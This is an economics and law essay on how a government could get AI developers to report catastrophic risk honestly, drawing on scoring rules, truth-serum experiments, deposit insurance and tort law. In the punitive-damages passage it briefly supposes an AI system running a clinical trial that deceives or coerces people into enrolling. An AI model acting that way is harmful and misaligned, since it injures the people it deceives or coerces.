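For an indemnity fee, the gain is the saving compared with the highest possible report. If that report is m, a developer that reports q saves L(m − q). The government subtracts this amount from the reward, and the developer also pays the fee Lq. In total the developer receives

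scoring payment − L(m − q) − Lq = scoring payment − Lm

The report now affects only the scoring payment. If the highest report is 1%, every developer effectively pays $1 billion. One that reports 0.1% pays a $100 million fee and loses the other $900 million from its reward. A developer that actually cut its risk from 1% to 0.1% would lose the same $900 million, which would cancel the saving on its fee.

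Boutilier's theorem covers every reward based on the report and the outcome, so no other formula of this kind avoids the problem. The only risk-based charge the theorem allows is one the developer pays if the catastrophe happens, and that charge works only up to the amount the developer can pay.

If the government knows the gain from each possible decision only to within a margin, lying can earn the expert at most twice that margin. The limit falls to the margin itself if the government always uses the same point in each gain's range of possible values, such as the lowest. When the expert must choose from a list of answers, this limit can be enough for complete honesty. Suppose the government subtracts its estimate of the saving, which has a margin of $100 million, and offers the answers 0.1%, 1% and 10%. An outcome-scored logarithmic reward then needs a scale of about $15 billion to keep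 developers honest, instead of $64 billion, because it only has to outweigh the error in the estimate.

According to Boutilier, an expert who can refuse to participate may have to receive as much as it would get from the decision it likes best. Paying this much is worthwhile only if the expert's stake is small compared with the decision-maker's. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose interests match the decision-maker's, who have little at stake, or whom the decision-maker can compel to answer. Independent experts have little at stake, and Trout's program would compel developers to answer.

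### Who would pay for honesty

A government can keep the risk-based fee and still pay nothing for honesty on average, if developers can lose money on their reports. The economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that when people's private information is correlated, an organizer can generally design payments that make them reveal it at no average cost. The organizer attaches to each answer a bet on what other people will say. On average, the bet breaks even for someone who gives that answer honestly and loses money for someone who does not.

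In the two-answer survey, the bet could pay a developer $2.44 billion if a randomly chosen expert agrees with it and charge it $3.37 billion if the expert disagrees. A developer that answers honestly expects 58% agreement and breaks even on average. One that answers 0.1% when its evidence points to 1% expects 42% agreement and loses $0.93 billion on average, slightly more than it saves on the fee. Honest developers still pay a fee of $1 billion if their risk is 1% and $100 million if it is 0.1%, so reducing the risk remains worthwhile.

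This bet is the best version of the plan to pay more, and it costs the government nothing on average. But an honest developer has a 42% chance of owing $3.37 billion, so the bet works only for developers that can pay that much. Scoring against many experts reduces the possible loss to about $1.6 billion and its probability to 30%.

Miller and colleagues suggest two ways to fund the payments. If there are at least three respondents, each can fund the payment to another whose score they cannot influence, which balances the budget exactly. Or the organizer can collect a deposit or an entry fee in advance. A fixed entry fee does not affect anyone's answer, because respondents pay the same amount whatever they say. If nobody can lose money and there is no entry fee, the government must cover the whole cost. A developer would then receive nothing for disagreement and $5.8 billion for agreement,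 or about $3.4 billion on average, more than three times its $1 billion fee.

The cost would be far higher if the government paid independent experts on the same scale. In a survey of five developers and 95 experts, the experts alone would receive about $320 billion on average, while the developers' fees would bring in at most $5 billion. The full version of the Truth Serum avoids this cost because its scores add up to zero, but an expert whose answer was in the 30% minority would then lose about $1.4 billion on that answer, even at $3.1 billion per unit.

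The method of Miller and colleagues does not require paying everyone on the same scale. An expert with no fee to save by underreporting risk needs only enough to make careful thought worthwhile, perhaps thousands of dollars, and the developer's incentive depends on the expert's answer, not the expert's pay. A government could run one survey with two pay scales and reserve the billions for developers. Boutilier finds that the subsidy in a related market design grows in proportion to the number of experts who have a stake in the decision, so the total cost would depend on how many developers took part.

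Peer-scored rewards also have equilibria in which people lie together. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to make honesty pay more than any of these equilibria when there are only two possible answers. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, players who faced peer-scored rewards repeatedly soon learned to coordinate on false reports, and were less honest than players who received a fixed payment.

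### Evidence that only the developer has

A peer-scored reward pays for a developer's private knowledge only if that knowledge changes what the developer expects other people to answer. Suppose a developer's evidence first points to a risk of 0.1%, so it expects 58% of the experts to agree with that answer. An internal test then convinces it that the risk is 1%. The experts have not seen the test, so the developer has no reason to change its prediction of their answers.

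The developer now expects 42% agreement if it answers 1% and 58% if it answers 0.1%. At $18 billion per unit, answering honestly costs it about $0.93 billion in expected reward, in addition to the $0.9 billion increase in its fee. A larger scale makes this worse because it increases the penalty for disagreeing with people who lack the evidence.

Lehmann illustrates a simpler version of the problem with a game that pays two people for giving the same label to a picture. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the exact species. The Truth Serum and the method of Miller and colleagues don't simply reward agreement, but they still require that a person's evidence help predict other people's answers. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge that their payments may fail when buyers have other private information about the product.

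Miller and colleagues propose letting people report any additional information that affects their predictions. The developer could then tell the government that it believes the risk is 1% but expects only 42% of experts to say so. This removes the penalty for honesty but doesn't reward it, because the developer would make the same prediction if it hid the test. The expected score lost by lying is therefore zero, and scaling up the score cannot raise that loss to $0.9 billion.

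The government could restore the connection by showing the experts the test results before they answer, but this would give up the confidentiality that Trout's survey offers. It could also score developers against one another, since several may have found similar dangers in their systems. Each developer would then have to trust the others to be honest, even though they all save money by lying. Paying more works best for evidence that developers and independent experts share, but the government could get that evidence from the experts alone.

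### Experiments with paid incentives to lie

Weaver and Prelec tested whether the Truth Serum could compete with payments for lying. They asked people which items they recognized on a list that included historical figures and scientific terms. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognize them was lying or careless.

In the first experiment, 133 people considered 72 items. Some received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. Others could win $25 if their Truth Serum score was in the top third, and another group had both incentives. In the second experiment, 117 students considered 60 items. The payment for each claimed item rose to 25 cents. Students scored with the Truth Serum received $1.50 per unit of score and saw their earnings after every item. The table shows how many of the nonexistent items each group claimed to recognize.

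| Incentives | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 24% |
| Payment per claimed item | 42% | 55% |
| Truth Serum | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

The Truth Serum almost entirely cancelled the effect of the payments for lying. Weaver and Prelec had deliberately made honesty more profitable. In the first experiment, people with both incentives could have earned another $4.17 by claiming every item, while the chance of winning the $25 was worth $8.33 on average, about twice as much. In the second, someone who claimed everything would have earned about 8 cents per item, but the students earned 35 cents. The results support the principle that a large enough reward for honesty can outweigh a reward for lying. They do not show how people behave when the two rewards are nearly equal.

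Part of the effect may have come from the instructions. The researchers told people that the scoring method rewarded honesty, and in the first experiment they added that an MIT professor had invented it. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and argues that most experiments on the Truth Serum test whether people believe such a claim, not whether the formula itself works. Some of Weaver and Prelec's results suggest that people do respond to the formula. In the second experiment, the share of nonexistent items claimed by students with both incentives fell by about 18 percentage points over the survey as they saw more of their earnings. In a third experiment, 27 people received the payments without any explanation, and they too became more accurate over time. They claimed 19% of the nonexistent items overall, compared with 24% in the second experiment's control group and 13% in its Truth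 Serum group.

Frank and colleagues (2017), whose experiments Lehmann reviews, asked people online to report the results of their own coin flips and dice rolls. They paid extra for heads and for higher numbers, which gave people a reason to lie. Telling people that honest answers would maximize their score reduced the exaggeration, but showing them their scores had little further effect. The theory behind the Truth Serum gives no reason to expect honesty here, because one person's coin flip reveals nothing about anyone else's, so the improvement probably came from the message. A developer with billions at stake would check the formula instead of relying on the message.

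Lehmann also describes an experiment by Barrage and Lee (2010) in which about 40% of students voted to donate money to a public good when the donation was real, and 81% when it was hypothetical. Describing the Truth Serum to them reduced the hypothetical figure to 66%, but only women and inexperienced participants became more honest. Developers would soon be experienced, because they would answer the same survey every year. After reviewing more than 25 methods, Lehmann finds the evidence that they improve accuracy "sparse and generally weak" and does not yet recommend them for use in policy.

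The sums in these experiments were tiny compared with an indemnity fee. A student in Weaver and Prelec's second experiment could earn at most $15 from claiming every item, while the developer in the standard example saves $0.9 billion, 60 million times as much. People also lied less than they could have. In the first experiment, those who were paid only for claiming items claimed 43 of the 72 on average, giving up $2.89 per person. Weaver and Prelec suggest that they wanted to think of themselves as honest, but that motive may do little to restrain a company that could save $0.9 billion.

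## The view that a developer must stand to lose what it saves

In the two-answer survey, a bet on the experts' answers kept developers honest at no average cost to the government, but it could leave an honest developer owing $3.37 billion. According to the second view, no formula can remove that exposure. If safer developers are to pay less, a developer that claims to be safe must risk losing money, and it must have the money to lose. The bet relies on Crémer and McLean's result, which assumes that people can pay. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) lists limited liability and budget constraints among the reasons such schemes may fail.

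### The smallest payment swing

Suppose one developer believes its risk is 1% and another believes its risk is 0.1%, and the government cannot tell which is which. Each reports a risk. Later everyone observes a signal, such as whether the catastrophe happened or what a randomly chosen expert answered. The government can base its charges on both the report and the signal.

A developer's net price is what it expects to pay, including the fee, minus what it expects to receive. A scheme that rewards safety must give the safe developer a lower net price than the risky one when both are honest. Let W be the payment swing for a developer that makes the low report. Let D be the largest gap between the two developers' probabilities for the same signal result or group of results.

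If the risky developer makes the low report, it faces the same possible payments as the safe developer, but with different probabilities. Its expected cost can exceed the safe developer's by at most W × D. It will be honest only if the low report costs it at least as much as the high one. Therefore

W × D ≥ difference in net price

This limit applies to every scheme in which developers care only about expected money and cannot influence the signal, whether the government calls the payments rewards, fines or bets. The table shows the smallest swing that can support a price difference of $0.9 billion.

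| Signal | Probability for each developer | D | Smallest swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe itself | 1% and 0.1% | 0.009 | $100 billion |
| One expert's answer, weak evidence | 51% and 49% | 0.02 | $45 billion |
| A serious but survivable incident | 10% and 5% | 0.05 | $18 billion |
| One expert's answer, stronger evidence | 58% and 42% | 0.16 | $5.6 billion |
| The majority answer of many experts | 70% and 30% | 0.40 | $2.3 billion |

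The peer-scored payments in the two-answer survey were already close to these minimums, so better formulas could save very little. When no expert has seen the evidence, D is zero, so no swing is large enough.

If the signal is the catastrophe itself and a developer can lose only $20 billion, the prices for a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk can differ by at most $180 million. The developer would therefore save at most that much by cutting its risk from 1% to 0.1%, although the reduction is worth $900 million to society. The government could collect more money by adding a flat charge, but that would give the developer no reason to reduce its risk.

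The government could in principle supply the rest of the swing. It would take the developer's $20 billion after a catastrophe and pay the developer $80 billion in every other year. Because catastrophes are rare, the government would have to charge nearly $80 billion in advance to recover its payments, and a developer with $20 billion does not have that much.

Economists who study regulation have examined the same constraint. *Contractual Design with Correlated Information Under Limited Liability* considers an agent with private information and a signal correlated with that information. When payments to the agent cannot be negative, limited liability causes trouble only if the signal responds too weakly to the private information. The agent then profits from what it knows, and the outcome is worse than the ideal, though still better than with no signal. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel (2006), in *Optimal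 state-contingent regulation under limited liability*, derive the best scheme for a regulated firm whose losses are capped in every outcome. Their signal is a publicly observable shock to the firm's costs, which happens far more often than a catastrophe.

### The penalty that an honest fee requires

Bank regulators face a similar problem when they let banks estimate their own risk. Sizova (2021), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, considers a bank that makes an investment of size one and privately knows the probability ω that it will fail. The bank reports a probability, and the regulator uses the report to set K, the share of the investment that the bank must fund with its own capital, and T, a penalty that it owes if the investment fails. A lower report reduces the capital requirement but raises the penalty. For a risk-neutral bank, honesty is optimal when

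extra penalty ÷ capital saved = 1/ω

The bank gets the saving for certain but pays the penalty only with probability ω. So the safer a bank claims to be, the faster its penalty has to rise. Each dollar it saves in advance must add $100 to the penalty if the risk is 1%, and $1,000 if the risk is 0.1%.

For a risk-averse bank, Sizova multiplies 1/ω by (T/(1 − K))^γ, where T is the penalty, 1 − K is the part of the investment funded by deposits, and γ measures risk aversion. If the penalty is smaller than the deposits, this factor is below one, so the penalty can rise more slowly. But risk aversion can only partly make up for a lack of assets, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Sizova keeps the penalty between zero and the size of the investment. If failure probabilities are no higher than 1%, a penalty equal to the whole investment can support a difference in capital requirements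 of at most 1% of the investment. Sizova also finds that the penalties banks actually face encourage them to underreport.

The same condition turns the indemnity fee into an honest one. Suppose the highest possible risk is 1%. A developer that reports q pays the fee Lq in advance, and after a catastrophe it owes a further

L ln(0.01/q)

A developer that believes its risk is p and reports q expects to pay Lq + pL ln(0.01/q) in total. As q rises, the fee rises at the rate L and the expected penalty falls at the rate Lp/q. These rates are equal only when q = p, and the total is higher at every other report. The formula therefore makes reporting exactly p the developer's best choice, which no fixed reward scale could do.

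With a covered loss of $100 billion, the payments are as follows.

| Report | Fee in advance | Penalty after a catastrophe | Expected total if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| 0.5% | $500 million | $69 billion | $847 million |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $230 billion | $330 million |
| 0.01% | $10 million | $461 billion | $56 million |

A developer that honestly reports a 0.1% risk owes about $230 billion, more than twice the covered loss, if that loss occurs. Its expected total payment is more than three times the $100 million of harm it expects to cause.

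If the developer has only $20 billion, the formula stops working, because all penalties above $20 billion cost it the same. Once its report is below about 0.82%, it can keep lowering the fee without risking a larger loss. It does best by reporting zero. If the risk is 1%, it then expects to lose only $200 million, as it would under ordinary liability, while an honest report would cost it $1 billion.

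A developer that could pay the penalties would not need the fee. Suppose the government wants every honest developer's net price to equal its expected harm, pL. When a developer's belief about its risk rises by a small amount, its expected payment rises by that amount times the payment swing. The net price must rise by L per unit of risk, so the swing must be exactly L at every report. The developer then owes the full $100 billion after a catastrophe and nothing otherwise, whatever it reported. This is plain liability, which requires no report and achieves the smallest possible swing in the table.

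The argument is therefore circular if the catastrophe is the signal. The government wants a fee in advance because the developer cannot pay damages afterwards, but it can get honest reports and charge a fair fee only if the developer can pay those damages. The largest technology companies might be able to pay $100 billion, so the government could hold them liable instead of charging a fee. A startup with $20 billion could not pay that much, and the fee was meant for companies like it.

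The circularity also applies to other signals in the two-developer case. If an incident is more likely at a risky developer, the government can charge for the incident and get the same price difference from the same swing. A report is still useful because it gives the government an estimate before any incident, but it does not let a developer with limited assets face a larger price difference.

### Whether deposit insurance can be fairly priced

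Economists long debated a similar question in banking. Deposit insurance repays a bank's customers if the bank fails, and a flat premium lets risky banks take chances at the insurer's expense. A risk-based premium is the obvious remedy, but banks know more about their loans than the insurer does. In *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?*, Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992) considered an insurer that offers banks a choice of premiums linked to the capital they report. They concluded that in a competitive, deregulated industry, no such menu can both reflect risk and get banks to report honestly unless deposits carry a subsidy.

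Consider two banks, one with a 1% chance of failing and losing all its deposits and the other with a 0.1% chance. A fair premium on $10 billion of deposits is $100 million for the first bank and $10 million for the second. If the risky bank chooses the safe bank's contract, it pays $10 million for insurance worth $100 million. The insurer could try to deter it by allowing safe banks fewer insured deposits. But a risky bank that pays a fair premium makes no profit from its insurance, so it prefers the safe bank's contract if that contract covers any deposits at all. The insurer can therefore deter it only by offering safe banks no insurance. Similarly, a developer that bears its full liability has no indemnity.

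Chan and colleagues allow one exception, when the insurer is less risk-averse than anyone else in the economy. Insurance sold at its expected cost would then presumably be worth more to banks than they paid for it, so a bank would lose something by accepting less.

Freixas and Rochet (1995), in *Fair pricing of deposit insurance*, reply that fair pricing becomes possible once banks have a real economic reason to manage deposits. Suppose each dollar of deposits earns a bank 0.9 cents a year for the services it provides. The risky bank earns $90 million on $10 billion of deposits after paying a fair premium. If the safe bank's contract allows only $5 billion of deposits, the risky bank would earn $45 million by switching to it, plus $45 million from the cheaper premium. The risky bank therefore gains nothing by switching, and both banks can honestly choose their own contracts.

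This example also suggests why Freixas and Rochet think fair pricing is never desirable. The safe bank must turn away half its customers to prove it is safe. Letting some banks subsidize others would reduce this waste, although subsidies create unfair competition and can keep weak banks in business. Freixas and Rochet calculate a premium schedule that balances this waste against those harms and charges no bank an exactly fair premium. The AI equivalent would make developers that claim a low risk train or sell less than those that admit a high one, which would reveal honest estimates by holding back the safest developers.

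The two papers differ mainly in what they assume a bank loses when it has fewer deposits. In the model of Chan and colleagues, competition has removed every profit from deposits except underpriced insurance, so the bank has nothing else to lose. Craine (1995), in *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance and Bank Charter Policy*, uses a similar model but assumes that customers have no perfect substitute for insured accounts. Banks then earn enough on those accounts for a fairly priced system to exist. They still choose portfolios that are too risky, because fair premiums remove the subsidy but not the incentive to gamble.

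Other economists change what the regulator can see or do. Yoon and Mazumdar (1996), in *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance, Incentive Compatible Regulations, and Bank Asset Choices*, find that fair pricing is possible even when banks compete, if the regulator observes the interest rates banks charge on loans. Freixas and Gabillon (1996), in *Optimal Regulation of a Fully Insured Deposit Banking System*, do not require premiums to be fair. Their best menu offers good banks a lower premium in return for holding more capital, while the worst banks pay a high premium and face no capital requirement. The industry as a whole receives a subsidy, which compensates banks for revealing what they know.

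An AI developer probably resembles the banks in Freixas and Rochet's model more than those in Chan and colleagues' model, because it earns money from its systems and not only from cheap government cover. Fair pricing with honest reporting may therefore be possible in principle. But the developer would have to give up profitable business in proportion to how safe it claimed to be, and the government would have to know how much that business was worth.

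### Posting the money in advance

A simpler way to increase what the developer stands to lose is to make it set the money aside before it trains a model. If the developer placed $100 billion of government bonds with a trustee and forfeited them after a catastrophe, it would bear the whole covered loss, so the fee could be zero and nobody would need a report.

Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, recommend looking at deposit insurance in the same way. They argue that the impossibility result depends on assuming that banks can raise capital at no extra cost but cannot buy safe assets. If banks can do both, the regulator can require them to back all insured deposits with risk-free bonds and charge no premium. A bank would be indifferent between this rule and fairly priced insurance. The economists Robert Merton and Zvi Bodie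 had proposed a version of the rule in 1993, with Treasury bills as collateral.

But raising capital does cost money. In an example, Kupiec and O'Brien (1998) assume that a bank loses 20 cents of every dollar it raises from new shareholders, because it has to pay fees and convince outsiders that the shares are worth buying. On those terms, a developer with $20 billion would have to raise $100 billion to get the $80 billion it lacks, and would lose $20 billion doing so. That loss is 20 times the expected harm from a year at 1% risk. The developer could use the same collateral for many years, which would spread the cost, but few startups could raise that much.

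New investors would also want to know the risk, since they could lose most of the money. The developer would have the same reason to give them a low estimate as it had with the government. Investors can at least refuse to pay, and buyers of catastrophe bonds, which lose their value after a specified disaster, already make this kind of judgment.

A regulator could try to reduce the cost by requiring more capital only from the companies that need it. Kupiec and O'Brien test this idea on four imaginary banks, each with a different set of three possible loans. With full information and fair premiums, the banks produce a combined value of 232.3 in the model's units. If the regulator knows each bank's opportunities but cannot monitor its later choices, a separate capital requirement for each bank gives a total of 223.6. If the regulator doesn't know which bank is which and offers all four sets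 of terms, every bank claims to be bank A, whose terms are the most favorable.

The best honest menu contains a single contract. Every bank must hold capital worth at least 35.1% of its risky assets, and none pays a premium. The combined value falls to 211.3, about 9% below the ideal. The menus of Chan and colleagues fail here because these banks cannot be ranked from safe to risky on one scale. AI developers may be just as hard to rank, since one may have a more capable system and another weaker security. In that case, a uniform stake might be the best a government could achieve.

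### Charging for smaller and more frequent events

The swing can be much smaller if the government scores developers on something that happens more often. Insurers already do this with retrospective premiums, which they adjust after the policy period according to the policyholder's losses. Nagarajan and Sealey (1997) find in *State-Contingent Bank Regulation* that simple rules can solve the incentive problems in bank regulation without losing any efficiency, but only if the regulator sets some prices after the fact.

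Suppose a developer with a 1% catastrophic risk has a 10% chance of a serious but survivable incident in a year, and a developer with a 0.1% risk has a 5% chance. A developer that reports a 0.1% risk pays the $100 million fee, then receives $0.9 billion if the year passes without an incident or pays $17.1 billion if there is one. On average, the safer developer breaks even on these later payments, while the riskier one loses $0.9 billion, which cancels what it saves on the fee by underreporting.

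A developer with $20 billion could just afford this. If the government could observe 20 independent periods or products instead of one, with the same probabilities in each, it could charge only developers with two or more incidents. D would rise from 0.05 to about 0.34, and the smallest swing would fall from $18 billion to $2.6 billion. For a company with limited assets, observing more periods or products is the most promising way to enlarge the stake or sharpen the signal. It works only if incidents reveal the kind of risk that leads to catastrophe and developers cannot hide them, and both assumptions are hard to check.

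#### Punitive damages for related harms

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would use the courts for this purpose. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that compensation would not be feasible. He therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages to awards for smaller harms related to those disasters. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The developer pays for their injuries and for the risk that a similar failure could have been catastrophic.

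*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could ever collect compensation for, estimated as of when the developer trained or released the system. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the system was expected to cause. EP measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce this plaintiff's kind of injury, and EA is the average of that measure over all compensable injuries.

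For a developer with a 1% risk of a $100 billion catastrophe, N is $1 billion. If the system was expected to cause $200 million of compensable harm and the plaintiff suffered $10 million of it, the punitive award is $50 million. If precautions against that kind of injury reduce the catastrophic risk only half as much as precautions do on average, the award is $25 million. Over all cases, the developer expects to pay $1 billion, the same as the indemnity fee.

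This scheme needs no report from the developer, so the developer saves nothing directly by underreporting. The court has to estimate N instead. Weil suggests that outside evaluators list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each one, the probability that the system could do it and the probability that it would. The court would use only what the developer knew or should have known at the time, and would not raise its estimate just because a smaller harm had occurred.

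How much the developer owes depends heavily on how CT is defined. Suppose there is a 5% chance of one compensable accident and no chance of any other. If CT is the expected harm, dividing by it multiplies the award by 20, so the developer owes $20 billion after the accident, or $1 billion on average. But Weil also suggests that courts could calculate CT from the harm the system has actually done. The developer would then owe only $1 billion after the accident, or $50 million on average, and would have little reason to worry about the catastrophe.

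Even with the right definition, the developer's assets limit the scheme. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the scheme fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller harms. A company that can lose at most $20 billion reaches its limit earlier, while these smaller harms still occur. If the chance of a compensable accident fell from 5% to 2.5% and the catastrophic risk stayed the same, the award would have to double to $40 billion to keep the expected payment at $1 billion. The company could still pay only $20 billion, so its expected payment would fall to $500 million.

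The developer could therefore save money by preventing the warnings and leaving the larger danger alone. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this temptation and proposes to counter it by giving heavy weight to how closely each harm relates to the catastrophe. That weighting can direct the damages to the right cases, but the developer may still be unable to pay them.

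Trout objects that punitive damages for harms that have not happened would be unprecedented, might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, and would change doctrine throughout tort law. Trout also expects courts to produce improvised estimates that vary widely and leave out much of the available information. Weil agrees that the law would have to change. According to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and a legislature is more likely than the courts to remove that requirement. But a statute would not settle whether such damages violate due process.

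The objection that estimates vary is weaker than it looks. A developer that cares about expected money responds to the average award, so random errors do little harm unless the awards exceed its assets. Consistent errors matter more, and both proposals have a weakness here. Courts would have to wait for an accident. Trout's survey produces estimates every year, but some of them come from developers that gain by giving low ones.

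Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their systems become more capable, and still recommended both measures in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026). An insurer could restrain a developer that underrates the risk or expects no warnings, but the insurance requirement would not raise the stake above the roughly $20 billion of cover that a company can buy.

### When nobody survives to collect

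Payments that depend on the catastrophe, including forfeited collateral, cannot deter a developer if the catastrophe is human extinction. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against such risks too. A developer's owners and managers would die with everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful but no reason to report honestly, since they would die whatever they had reported.

Only signals that arrive beforehand, such as other people's answers, smaller accidents and test results, can then support a difference in price. If a developer's knowledge of the danger changes none of these signals, D is zero and the government cannot charge that developer more than one that really is safer.

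Even with a perfect signal, the sums may be more than a developer can pay. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is then an expected harm of $80 billion, and a developer that reduced the chance to one in ten million should pay $72 billion less. Because D cannot exceed one, the payment swing would have to be at least $72 billion. If a company has $20 billion, a government could charge it a small fraction of the expected harm and accept a weaker incentive, or refuse to let it train the system.

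## The view that a developer's report should not affect its own fee

A government can remove a developer's reason to lie instead of finding a stake large enough to keep it honest. Under own-report exclusion, as Trout proposes it, a developer still answers the survey, but its fee depends only on the answers of independent experts and perhaps other developers.

### Why a small reward is enough

If the others put the risk at e, the developer pays Le whatever it reports. It therefore expects to keep

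expected honesty reward − Le

Only the reward depends on the report, so the developer does best by telling the truth under any proper scoring rule. In the standard example, reporting 0.1% instead of 1% saves nothing in fees and still costs the developer about $14,000 under the logarithmic rule with a $1 million scale. A developer that honestly reported 1% would owe about $4.6 million after a catastrophe, which most startups could pay.

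Economists call a rule impartial when nobody's statement can affect their own outcome. Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg (2023), in *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights*, trace the idea to Geoffroy de Clippel and colleagues, who studied how to divide a dollar among people who judge one another's shares. Olckers and Walsh (2022), in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, survey the later research, most of it about competitors who help choose the winner of a prize. When each person receives a grade, such as an indemnity fee, and cares only about that grade, the simplest impartial rule computes it from other people's reports.

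Preventing people's reports from affecting their own outcomes is harder with prizes than with fees. If each person nominates one other and exactly one must win, no impartial rule can guarantee both that a unanimous choice wins and that the winner has at least one nomination. Fees avoid this problem because the government can set each one separately. If it had to raise a fixed total, a higher fee for one developer would mean a lower fee for another, and a developer could gain by what it said about its rivals. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) describes a rule that would raise a fixed total without letting a developer's report affect its own fee. To raise $3 billion from five developers, the government would have each of them divide $600 million among the other four, and each would pay the sum of what the others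 assigned to it.

Under an impartial rule, people have no reason to lie, but they have no reason to be honest either. *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations* (2013) identifies this indifference as the main drawback of its own impartial scheme, because it leaves people very open to collusion. The honesty reward gives them a reason to tell the truth. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, note that an impartial rule can in principle be combined with peer-scored payments, so that people strictly prefer to judge others truthfully. They contrast this with a program at the US National Science Foundation, in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals and improved their own chances by agreeing with the other reviewers.

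Even when a developer's report does not affect its fee, the reward still has to suit the evidence, because a peer-scored reward penalizes the developer for reporting a danger that the experts have not seen.

Each developer would also influence its rivals' fees. Trout notes that developers could all save money by agreeing to give low estimates, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. A developer might even exaggerate its rivals' risk. Similarly, Olckers and Walsh describe a study in which employees gave lower grades to coworkers competing for the same promotion.

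Ignoring a developer's report when setting its own fee can also make the safer developer pay more. Suppose developers A and B agree that A is twice as risky, but A gives higher estimates overall. A puts its own risk at 2% and B's at 1%, while B puts A's at 0.8% and its own at 0.4%. If each pays according to the other's estimate, A owes $800 million and B owes $1 billion. Olckers and Walsh cite proofs that rules which ignore self-evaluations cannot fully avoid such reversals. Having a large panel of experts assess both developers makes these reversals much less likely.

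The panel must also have no stake in the fee. A former employee who still owns shares, or a researcher who hopes for a job at the company, could underestimate the risk to lower the company's fee. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, found this kind of favoritism among small business owners in India, who ranked one another's prospects before the researchers gave out cash grants. According to VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*, the researchers told half of the respondents that their rankings would influence the $100 grants, and those respondents favored friends and family. Payments for accuracy reduced the bias, which suggests that modest rewards can work when the respondents' stake in the outcome is also modest.

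### Evidence that never reaches the fee

The main objection to excluding a developer's report from its own fee calculation is that this leaves out the developer's private knowledge, which the survey was meant to price. In the two-answer survey, the fee still reflects some of this knowledge because the developer's evidence overlaps with the experts'. If the fee follows the experts' average answer, a developer whose evidence points to 1% expects to pay $622 million, and one whose evidence points to 0.1% expects to pay $478 million. These expected fees differ by $144 million, whereas fully risk-based fees would differ by $900 million.

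Evidence that only the developer has does not affect its fee. If an internal test raises the developer's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% while the experts' estimate stays at 0.1%, the developer still pays $100 million for a risk it now values at $1 billion. The government would learn of the higher estimate from an honest report but could not charge for it.

Excluding the developer's report from the fee calculation also weakens its incentive to take care. Suppose a $500 million precaution cuts the risk from 1% to 0.1%, which prevents $900 million of expected harm. If the experts recognize only half of the improvement, the fee falls by $450 million and the developer loses money on the precaution. The developer could show the experts its evidence to lower its fee, but it would have no such reason to show them bad news. Experts could treat silence as a bad sign, though developers also have legitimate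 reasons to keep results secret.

Independent evaluators with inside access could supply some of the information lost when a developer's report is excluded from setting its fee. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. The study shows that outsiders can form their own estimate from confidential evidence, although it measured the pace of research and not the probability of a catastrophe.

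Other experts could not check METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted version and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

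Readers of the public evidence can reach a different answer from readers of the private evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

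A few well-informed evaluators would have little effect on a simple average. If five of 95 experts had seen the evidence and answered 1% while the other 90 answered 0.1%, the fee would be only $147 million. The government could give the five more weight, but the fee would then depend heavily on what the developer chose to show them.

### Giving the report a small weight

A compromise is to let the developer's report count a little. If it has weight w and the others' estimate e has the rest, the fee is

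L[wq + (1 − w)e]

Lowering the report from p to q now saves wL(p − q). The formula for underreporting stays the same except that wL replaces L, so under a logarithmic reward the developer reports approximately

q = p/(1 + wL/b)

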